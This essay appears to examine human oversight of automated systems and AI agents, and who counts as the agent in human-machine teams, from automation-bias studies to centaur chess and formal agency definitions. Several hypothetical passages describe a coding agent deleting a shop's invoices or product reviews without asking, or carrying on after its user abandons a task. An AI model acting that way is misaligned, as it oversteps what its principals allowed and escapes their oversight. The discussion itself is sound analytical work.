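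Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

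Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". This is the problem of the weaker partner again, but here the operator's skills may also be declining.

She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training also has to teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. A company might reluctantly pay for this in a nuclear plant, but an online shop seems less likely to pay programmers to write code by hand one day a week.

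### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, for instance by accepting wrong advice from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

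| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, and some of the gap between people's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions must come from the right ones helping them. The scale also has several categories, so a wrong rating doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

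The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Most approval screens require this extra effort, since approving takes one click and rejecting means explaining what is wrong.

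Training may help people judge how far to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, chosen to be similar in age and education. Each person identified a target in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

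This evidence is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and they answered a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The public had done the same exercise in an earlier study, when people knew less about AI. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training made the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also warn against overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. The crew had the power to decide but lacked the time and calm to use the information they had.

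### Do people lose the skill itself?

Someone can accept bad advice and still be able to do the job alone. Bainbridge worried that this ability would fade, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs of that decline among doctors. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

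The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, so they had learned to find adenomas well before the AI arrived.

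But Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't rule out that busier doctors had hurried.

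Something besides lost skill may have affected the study's results. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they had it. This drop could be chance, but AI of this kind has usually raised detection in trials. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed in the examinations without AI.

In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

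| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, there was no significant change from before to after in either group. The results may be compatible with the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary.

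If so, the Polish doctors may have lost attention rather than skill, which would be much easier to fix. Neither study tested Bainbridge's longer-term concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

### Eight hours and 480 items

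Attention and skill are of little use without time. If the programmer has eight hours a day to review code changes and each needs ten minutes, she can check 48 a day. If the agent produces 480 a day, she can read 48 properly and let the other 432 through unread, or give each one a minute.

Whether she should skim all 480 changes for a minute each or check 48 of them for ten minutes each depends on how many faults she can catch in a minute. Suppose 24 of the 480 changes are faulty and a ten-minute check catches 90 per cent of faults. If she picks 48 changes at random, they will include 2.4 faulty ones on average, and she will catch about two. If a one-minute check catches only 20 per cent of faults, she will still catch about five by skimming everything. Skimming catches more faults whenever the catch rate of a one-minute check is more than a tenth that of a ten-minute check.

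But if she skims, she still approves 19 faulty changes, and a fault like deleting the invoices might be impossible to spot in a minute. She might also rely more on the agent's summary when she is in a hurry, though the evidence on this is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology.

Sampling makes better use of the full checks if she treats them as a test of the whole batch. If 24 of the 480 changes are faulty, a random sample of 48 has about a 93 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. If she finds one, she can send the whole batch back. A clean sample doesn't prove that the batch is sound, because even with 27 faulty changes she would have about a 5 per cent chance of drawing none. And if a single change deletes the invoices, she has only a one in ten chance of picking it. Sampling can detect common faults, but she needs a rule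 such as "always read changes that touch customers' records" to catch rare, serious ones.

Automated tests can check all 480. A test that creates a customer with invoices, deletes the customer and looks for the invoices would catch that disaster every time. But somebody has to think of the test first, and if the agent writes it, the agent may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the test. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm also applies to tests. The programmer could plant a few known faults to see whether the tests and reviewers catch them. Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The programmer should therefore probably tell her colleagues that some of the faults are planted.

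Tests, compulsory checks of risky changes and random checks of the rest would give her far more control than 480 one-minute approvals. She could also tell the agent to produce less. If she can do that, she is still in charge of the process even on days when she reads little of the code.

### Reverse centaurs

A worker whose pace is set by somebody else may have become what the writer Cory Doctorow calls a "reverse centaur", a person who assists a machine. *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021), a post on his blog Pluralistic, gives the example of warehouse workers. Robots are good at carrying goods but bad at picking them up, so people do the picking. A worker who walks around the warehouse picks about 100 items an hour, while one in an automated warehouse picks more than 300, at a speed the robots set.

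The same thing can happen to people whose job is to check. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow discusses a newspaper supplement that recommended books a chatbot had made up. One freelancer had produced nearly all of its 64 pages. A journalist who had once compiled similar lists recalled working with two other interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. He contrasts this with his own use of an AI tool that he had chosen and could stop using. He used it to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts and find a quotation, which he then checked against the recording.

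An overworked writer without AI would have made mistakes too, so these might just be stories about bad employers. Doctorow would largely agree, since he says the problem is power, not automation. Miessler has a better reply in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, where he describes the reverse centaur as a stage on the way to full automation. A delivery driver does less and less until the van can run without anyone. Giving drivers more say would then improve a job that is about to disappear. That may be right about some jobs, but the stage could last for years, and knowing it is temporary doesn't help workers who get hurt in the meantime.

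### Minotaurs

Military planners also hoped for centaurs. Paul Scharre, who popularised the idea of "centaur warfighting", expected people to direct teams of machines. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that machines will more often direct people. They call such teams minotaurs, after the creature in Greek myth with a bull's head on a man's body.

Their argument starts from the fact that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already combine reports from drones and satellites to pick out targets, while robots still struggle with mud, forests and loading weapons. It is therefore easier to replace the people who make decisions than the people who do the physical work. Battles are also getting faster, which leaves less time for human decisions. If an AI's advice is usually better than a soldier's own judgement, ignoring it puts lives at risk, so the advice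 gradually becomes, in effect, an order. Armies that accept this will tend to beat those that don't.

Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some existing "centaurs" are already "minotaurs", with the machine in charge. A US system for shooting down incoming rockets and shells requires a person to authorise each engagement, and Scharre treats it as a model centaur. If the operator almost never contradicts the machine, Sparrow and Henschke see little reason to say that the operator is in charge.

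The West Point results suggest that trained people don't simply obey machines, but this doesn't answer Sparrow and Henschke's argument, which is about good machines. Better calibration protects against bad machines, but a well-calibrated officer would still follow one that was nearly always right.

Another answer is to move people further from the individual decision. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) compares autonomous weapons to elephants in ancient armies, whose handlers knew the animals well enough to manage them without choosing every step. It proposes that trained operators watch for patterns in how the weapons behave. This could work at machine speed, but a pattern may become visible only after several wrong attacks, and Bainbridge said people are bad at watching for rare problems.

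The best reply, which Sparrow and Henschke partly make themselves, is that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where we draw its boundary. An AI might command a squad while a human officer commands the AI, and even an AI general could take its war aims from an elected government. People at the top would still do the framing. They would have real control, provided they had the time and knowledge to notice when the AI was pursuing their aims badly. But wherever we draw the boundary, the soldiers in the squad would still take orders from a machine.

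### Meaningful human control

If a human can be in control while so far from the action, we need a way to tell whether they are in control at all. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals mainly with weapons and self-driving cars.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The shop's agent should keep the invoices because the tax office may want them, and should be able to treat them differently if the law changes. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

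| Case | Does it respond to human reasons? | Does someone understand it and accept responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| SUPERMAN, the undersea arm, removes a nut | Yes, it stops when the nut comes free | Yes, the operator who entered the commands |
| The agent deletes the invoices after a one-minute check | No, the shop needed them | Doubtful, since the programmer didn't know what she was approving |
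| Robots set the pace in a warehouse | Yes, to the managers' wish for speed | Possibly the managers |

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A system can meet both while nobody is watching it, and having an "approve" button doesn't guarantee that it meets either. For the 480 changes, good tests and clear rules might do more for tracking than another hour spent approving changes by hand.

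The warehouse shows a limit of the idea, since the system may be under meaningful human control while the workers have hardly any control, because it follows the managers' reasons. We can use the two conditions to judge whether some human is in charge, but Doctorow's complaint is about which human it is. Tracking is also hard to check in advance. An agent may appear to respond to the shop's reasons for months, until a case comes up that nobody foresaw.

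### The moral crumple zone

The person with the button may have little control and still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

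One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the plane and never recovered. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. But they had to take over suddenly, with unreliable readings and little practice at flying by hand at that height. Bainbridge might have predicted these problems 26 years earlier.

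The idea doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. The freelance writer could have looked up a few of the books, even if he couldn't have checked all 64 pages properly. Judging someone fairly means asking what they could have done with the time and information they had, and who set those limits.

Requiring someone to accept responsibility can make things worse if companies treat it as a form to sign. Suppose the shop makes the programmer sign for all 480 changes each day. Every change now has her name beside it, but she has no more time to read them. If the invoices disappear, most of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set the quota and knew she could check only 48.

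## Is the agent the human, the machine or the pair?

Who is responsible for an action and who performed it are separate questions. The manager who set the quota may deserve the blame for the lost invoices but didn't delete them. Several philosophical theories bear on who performed an action, and they give different answers for a centaur.

ZackS's 2005 games are a good test for all of them. On move 23 of one game in the final, the two amateurs, Cramton and Stephen, overruled almost every engine and played a queen move. Were the two men playing, or the engines, or both together?

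### The engine as a tool

On the simplest view, Cramton and Stephen were the players and the engines were their tools, just as a carpenter makes a table even if an electric saw does most of the cutting. The two men wanted to win, made the final choice on each move, and could have switched Fritz 8 off at any time.

A saw has no aims, though, and a chess engine arguably does. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the capacity to act on both. These conditions are easy to meet. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) applies nearly the same ones to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. It keeps track of the position, aims to win and picks moves that tend to lead to a win. Fritz 8 meets the conditions for the same reasons.

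The tool view can allow that the machine is an agent, because people also use agents as tools. Köhler's examples include horses that carry riders and dogs that find drugs. A horse has aims and finds its own footing, but only the rider travels to the next village on purpose. Köhler classes animals and current AI systems as "minimal agents", which can act but can't be morally responsible.

A hypothetical entrant, the copyist, types every position into an engine and always plays the first move it displays. She wants to win and could refuse any move, so she qualifies as the player just as Cramton and Stephen do. But she could play the same games even if she didn't know how to give checkmate.

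Playing chess consists largely of choosing moves, so a person who copies her moves from an engine leaves most of the playing to it. Someone defending the tool view could reply that she is still the player, just as a driver who obeys a navigation app at every junction has still driven to Leeds, since the trip was her idea. But choosing the route is a smaller part of driving than choosing moves is of chess.

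Alternatively, the defender could require players to have their own reason, based on the position, for choosing a move. The copyist's only reason is that the engine recommends the move, which is a good reason if she is much weaker than the engine, but isn't based on the position. Cramton and Stephen had a reason based on the position on move 23, because they thought Black would have to misplace his queen. They may not have had one every time they followed the engines, so on this version of the view they played some of ZackS's moves more fully than others.

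### The engine as part of the player's mind

Perhaps the engines were part of the players' minds. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) discusses Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that this is part of their thinking, because we would call it thinking if it happened in the head. Philosophers call this test the parity principle.

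Cramton and Stephen used engines in much the same way when they tried out a candidate move to see the replies. If Cramton had worked through those replies in his head, everybody would have called it thinking about chess. By the parity principle, the engine's search was part of his thinking too. The player would then be Cramton, with the engine counted as part of him.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in the notebook that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga has a normal memory and recalls the address. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory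 does for her.

They pick out four features that make the notebook count, which the table applies to ZackS and the copyist.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | ZackS's prepared opening | ZackS's engines on move 23 | The copyist's engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Yes, if time allowed | Yes |
| He accepts the information automatically | Probably | No | Yes |
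| He consciously accepted it in the past | Yes | No | No |

The copyist's engine has every feature of Otto's notebook except past acceptance. The engines that Cramton and Stephen overruled lack more than that, because checking an engine's advice means treating it as somebody else's opinion. Good oversight therefore weakens the case that the human and the engine form a single extended mind. The lack of past acceptance might keep the engine out of the copyist's mind too, since Otto's notebook contains what he once learned, whereas the engine shows her judgements she never made. But Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that past acceptance is necessary.

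The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind isn't the same as being part of one. A thermostat and the air in a room constantly affect each other, but the air isn't part of the thermostat. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks in a notebook have only the meaning people give them. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) discusses a scientific objection from Robert Rupert. Old memories interfere with new ones, and people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, but neither effect occurs in a notebook.

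Clark and Chalmers base their argument on the notebook's role in explaining what Otto does, not only on his coupling with it. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there, and they think it needlessly complicated to say he believed only that the notebook contained the address. They also imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She may be slower than Inga, but she clearly has beliefs, so some differences from normal memory don't affect whether someone has a belief. O'Regan argues in a doctoral thesis that a test based on meaning, like Adams and Aizawa's, can't settle whether an outside aid is part of thinking or merely makes it possible.

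These replies suggest that location alone shouldn't decide whether an engine is part of a player's mind, but they don't establish what should. Suppose a surgeon had put Fritz 8 inside Cramton's skull, and it gave him moves he couldn't explain. Clark and Chalmers would probably count its calculations as part of his thinking. Cramton might reasonably answer that the chip had found the moves and he had only received them. If he is right about the chip, the engine on his desk wasn't part of his mind either.

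Clark and Chalmers also allow that a trusted collaborator can hold some of a person's beliefs. Stephen, who knew the engines well, might then have been part of Cramton's mind and vice versa, with the engines belonging to both minds. That would make them two overlapping players, although they entered the tournament as one, under the name ZackS.

### The team as a group agent

ZackS might instead have been a player in its own right. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups such as companies and courts can be agents, with judgements that don't simply repeat their members'. Pettit's earlier paper *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) shows how this can happen, using the example of three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant confessed under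 duress.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Two of the three judges want a retrial, but a majority rejects each of the two grounds for one. If the court votes on the outcome, it grants a retrial without accepting any ground for it. If it votes on each ground and uses those votes to decide the outcome, it refuses a retrial that most of its judges want.

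A group that follows the majority on every question can't be sure of being consistent. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma, and Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call it the doctrinal paradox when it happens in a court. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) suggests that members compare each vote with the earlier ones and, if the votes clash, discuss which to give up. The group may then hold a view that most of its members voted against.

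It's less clear that real courts have minds of their own in this sense. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks for evidence in how precedents work. If a court has its own mind, the premises it states should have full force in later cases even if only a minority of its judges believed them. The paper found no such gap between the court's attitudes and its members'.

Pettit doesn't count every joint effort as group agency. When people on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child, they act together, but they have no settled way of deciding what to do in a different emergency. Cramton and Stephen had a procedure they could apply to any chess position, so they were more like a small company than like the people on the beach.

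The engines are harder to classify as group members. Pettit's group members are human beings who knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, and Fritz 8 was not aware of any group. List is more open to mixed cases. He describes group agents as AI systems that run on social "hardware" instead of electronics, and expects new technology to blur the boundary between the two.

Most centaurs have only one human, who settles every disagreement. If she follows her own opinion each time, the pair's judgement is always the same as hers, and nothing like the court's refusal can happen. Pettit notes that a group with a single authorised spokesperson might really be one individual who has gained the power to act through others. By that reasoning, a human who actually uses her final authority is a more powerful individual rather than part of a group agent with her machine.

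The pair could have a view of its own if each partner answered a different question about a move. Suppose a queen move is worth playing only if it improves White's long-term prospects and is safe from tactical tricks. The person judges the long-term prospects, the engine checks the tactics, and the pair plays the move if both answers are yes.

| | Does it help in the long term? | Is it tactically safe? | Play it? |
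|---|---|---|---|
| Person's opinion | Yes | No | No |
| Engine's evaluation | No | Yes | No |
| Pair, with each partner deciding one question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each partner would reject the move alone, but together they play it. If the person believes the engine when it finds no tactical danger, however, she now accepts both answers herself, and the pair's conclusion is just her new opinion. The conclusion belongs to the pair alone only if she follows the rule while still expecting to lose material. A programmer would be in the same position if she released code because it passed the agent's tests, while still suspecting it was faulty.

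The online shop as a whole is a better candidate for a group agent than the pair of programmer and coding agent, because companies already have procedures for reaching decisions that no single employee makes. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing with AI agents among its members. It argues that the company wouldn't automatically lose its grasp of moral matters, which it has through its human members.

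List gives a practical reason for treating companies as agents. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no court held anyone adequately responsible. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed that gap.

### Can a person and a machine share an intention?

Two people can also act together without forming a new agent. If they go for a walk together, they share an intention, whereas strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. The philosopher Michael Bratman has a theory of shared intention that might, in principle, admit partners who can't be morally responsible. As Köhler sets it out, two partners intend to do something together if they meet three conditions:

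1. Each intends that the two of them do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because both have this intention, and through plans that fit together.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists further conditions from Bratman's work. Each partner's intention must persist partly because the other's does, and the partners must respond to each other as they act.

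Cramton and Stephen clearly shared an intention. Their plans didn't always fit at first, as when they argued over a promising position, but sharing an intention required only that they could find a way to continue that both accepted. Fritz 8 doesn't meet the first condition for sharing an intention, because it had no intention about what it and Cramton would do together. It searched for strong moves in whatever position it received and would have done the same for their opponent.

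A modern coding agent is a more serious candidate. It can work from a plan that the programmer has edited, change its own steps to suit hers, and say that "we" are building the feature. The wording proves little, but its behaviour could be better evidence. Suppose the programmer writes in the shared plan that she has given up on the feature. If the agent reads this and carries on because the task is still on its list, its goal didn't depend on hers in the way Bratman requires. If it stops, or asks whether she is sure, it behaves more like a partner.

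Köhler doubts that most machines will need to share intentions with anyone. A self-driving car does its job well if it aims to reach an address and the passenger aims to use it to get home, even if they have no shared aim of travelling together. Köhler wrote this in 2020, before people and AI agents commonly edited the same plan. He left open whether a machine could meet the conditions for sharing intentions. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that the capacity to organise one's own activities over time, with certain additions, is enough for acting together. Today's agents can plan over many steps, so they may already have part of what acting together requires.

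Other theories are much stricter. In Margaret Gilbert's theory, people who share an intention owe it to each other to do their part, so something that can't have obligations can't share an intention. John Searle treats "we intend" as a basic biological capacity, which rules out computers. *Acting with AI* (2026) borrows from Bratman's theory to address legal liability when AI agents cause harm, but doesn't claim that the agents are partners in the full moral or legal sense.

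### Agents under supervision

Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) gives machines a larger role than the tool view does but keeps humans responsible. A simple robot that looks for objects and puts them in a bucket has a basic kind of agency because it pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A self-driving car also follows traffic rules, and a person can stop it or take over, so Nyholm says it has "supervised" agency. It lacks responsible agency, which requires the ability to understand criticism and either defend one's actions or change them.

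Whether a supervised agent acts alone depends on who started the activity. A child who decides to play with toys while its parents watch is acting alone. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and makes sure the job goes well, Nyholm counts this as something they do together, even if the child does most of the work. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative and the child carries the gun, both take part, but the adult is responsible. By the same reasoning, Cramton, Stephen and the engines played ZackS's games together, with the two men in charge.

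Köhler accepts that such machines have supervised agency but denies that this makes them collaborators, because a car can be supervised without sharing an intention with its passenger. Köhler instead compares them with police dogs. The trainer must train the dog properly and warn users about the risks, and the handler must keep it from hurting bystanders. If either fails, we know whom to blame without calling the dog a colleague. Köhler seems to have the better argument, at least for Fritz 8. The child with the rake probably understands that it is helping its parent, which may be why Nyholm's example is convincing.

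Their disagreement makes little difference to who is responsible. Nyholm suggests identifying the responsible people by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. For ZackS, the answer to nearly every one of these questions is Cramton and Stephen.

For the 480 code changes, the answers point to different people. The programmer can stop the agent, the manager sets the quota, and the company that built the agent probably understands it best. Nobody observes most of what the agent does. Nyholm limits the account to machines that people can control and update, so it may not cover an agent whose supervisor has no time to supervise it.

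### Arguments for a joint agent

Some philosophers treat the human and the machine as one agent. In *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency*, a human–AI system counts as one agent if its parts have aligned goals, contribute different abilities and interact in a stable way. Borghoff and colleagues compare their closely integrated "Centaurian" systems to organisms. But *Cognitive Integration* points out that a body's cells aren't agents, whereas the human in such a system remains an agent and can still redirect the machine. The paper therefore proposes a new category, in which one agent can be part of a larger one.

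Its example is a flood rescue by autonomous drones and human operators. The AI departs from its preset protocol to evacuate people first, and the paper presents this as a sign of agency in the whole system. But the case looks just as much like a flexible AI working with human supervisors. The three criteria may also be too generous. A blind person and a guide dog seem to meet all of them, yet few people would call them a single agent.

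*Cognitive Integration* sets a stricter standard, requiring each part of such a system to be inseparable from it and indispensable to how it processes information. This is partly to avoid counting every website a scholar consults as part of her mind. ZackS's engines would probably fail this test, because the two men could have replaced Fritz 8 with another program between rounds.

Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, argue from healthcare that agency arises in the relations between people and machines. A robot can't act unless people deploy and maintain it, and people can't do that work without the robot. Each therefore depends on the other, but so do two people carrying a piano, and they are still two agents. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents, which a machine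 could have without merging with anyone.

### Three cases compared

The table below applies the five main theories to the queen move, the copyist's game, and a coding agent that deletes the shop's product reviews without asking anyone.

| Theory | Who played the queen move? | Who played the copyist's game? | Who erased the reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool view | Cramton and Stephen | The copyist, unless a player needs reasons to do with the position | The programmer or the shop, using the agent |
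| Extended mind | Cramton and Stephen, perhaps with the engines as part of their thinking | The copyist and her engine as one mind, unless past acceptance is necessary | Not the programmer, who never consulted the agent about reviews |
| Group agency | Cramton and Stephen, perhaps as a group | The copyist, as a more powerful individual | Perhaps the shop |
| Shared intention | Cramton and Stephen together | The copyist alone | The programmer and the agent together, but only if they met Bratman's conditions |
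| Supervised agency | The two men and the engines, with the men in charge | The copyist and the engine, with the copyist in charge | The agent and its supervisors, if they could really supervise it |

All five theories give Cramton and Stephen a leading part in the queen move, since they set the goal, understood the advice and had their own reason for rejecting it. The copyist is a harder case because she has the final choice but does none of the chess thinking. People who care most about who had the power to decide will call her the player, while those who care about where the thinking happened will name the engine, or the copyist and engine together as one mind. The theories disagree most about the reviews, because no human knew there was a choice to make.

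There may be no single right theory. Butterfill (2025) argues that each strategy for explaining shared intention correctly describes some cases that the others can't, partly because people can sometimes make a theory true by acting as it describes. Something similar may apply to centaurs. A programmer who lets her agent make the final decision on whether code is safe, and keeps to that rule, helps create a pair that can reach conclusions neither partner holds. If she goes back to deciding everything herself, the pair no longer has a view of its own.

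## Can a formal definition of agency settle who the agent is?

Kasparov, Fritz 5 and the pair may all qualify as agents under the working definition, and the philosophical theories give conflicting answers. Other researchers have looked for definitions precise enough to apply by experiment or calculation.

### A new rule for stalemate

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

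They illustrate the test with a mouse on an icy track of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way to the one it chose. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so a mouse that heads right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the probability that heading right succeeds falls to 0.30. Given enough tries to learn this, the mouse will head left.

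The experimenter can also check what the mouse wants by giving it cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

We can test a chess centaur in the same way by changing the rule for stalemate, in which the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. Stalemate is normally a draw, but suppose a tournament's organisers announce that it now counts as a win for the other player. White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's move. Moving the king to e6 produces stalemate, while any other move loses the pawn. The game is a draw either way under the old rule, so a fixed engine could still play the move that now wins, but only by luck, like the rock in the pipe.

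A human who has read the announcement will play the winning move whatever the engine recommends, and will probably reconfigure the engine before the next game. The human therefore passes the test, and so does the pair, because its moves change. The fixed engine fails. The copyist, who always plays her engine's first choice, passes only if she would look for a different engine.

The pair's success is weak evidence, because the pair adapts only in the sense that the human does, and a human with a paper notebook would pass the same test. Better evidence would be a change that the pair can handle but neither partner can handle alone. In a complicated endgame, for example, the human might know to aim for stalemate but need the engine to calculate how to force it, and the engine would need the human to tell it the new rule.

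Someone might object that the test is unfair because the engine only maximises a score its programmers wrote, with stalemate counted as a draw, and the announcement doesn't change how its moves affect that score. We could instead change how the pieces move, which would affect the score, but an engine with those rules built in would fail again. An engine that read the rules from a file and searched accordingly would pass.

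### Minutes, months and years

Kenton and colleagues classify the same device differently depending on whether they include the process that created it. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. Similarly, a trained program usually fails the test for agency even though its training process passes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

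An engine that retrains itself every night through self-play is harder to classify. It may learn to aim for stalemate within days if its practice games use the new stalemate rule, but otherwise it will keep getting better at chess under the old rule. If a person has to enter the new rule, the system that adapts includes that person. An engine that trained on the official results of its own tournament games could adapt without help, but stalemates are rare, so this might take a very long time.

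| System | Would it adapt during a game? | Would it adapt within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed engine | No | No |
| Fixed engine and its programmers | No | Yes |
| Engine that retrains on its tournament results | No | Perhaps |
| Human, with or without an engine | Yes | Yes |

A modern language model is hard to place in this table. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, but it can read the announcement and start playing for stalemate in the next game. We could say that its policy changed, or that the same policy received a new input. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that both descriptions are possible for any system that maps inputs to actions. We can count every change in its output as adaptation, or say that it never adapts because the mapping stays the same.

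*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency for AI systems and calls this "functional agency". The term covers what a system does and leaves aside whether it experiences anything.

### Two partners with one goal

Kenton and colleagues wrote an algorithm that uses such experiments to work out which decisions belong to which agent. They applied it to a common reinforcement learning design in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor", rather like the copyist, takes the action the critic rates highest. When the model includes the critic's predictions, the algorithm finds two agents, because the critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims only to follow its advice. A coarser model without those predictions contains one agent, which pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions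 as accurate.

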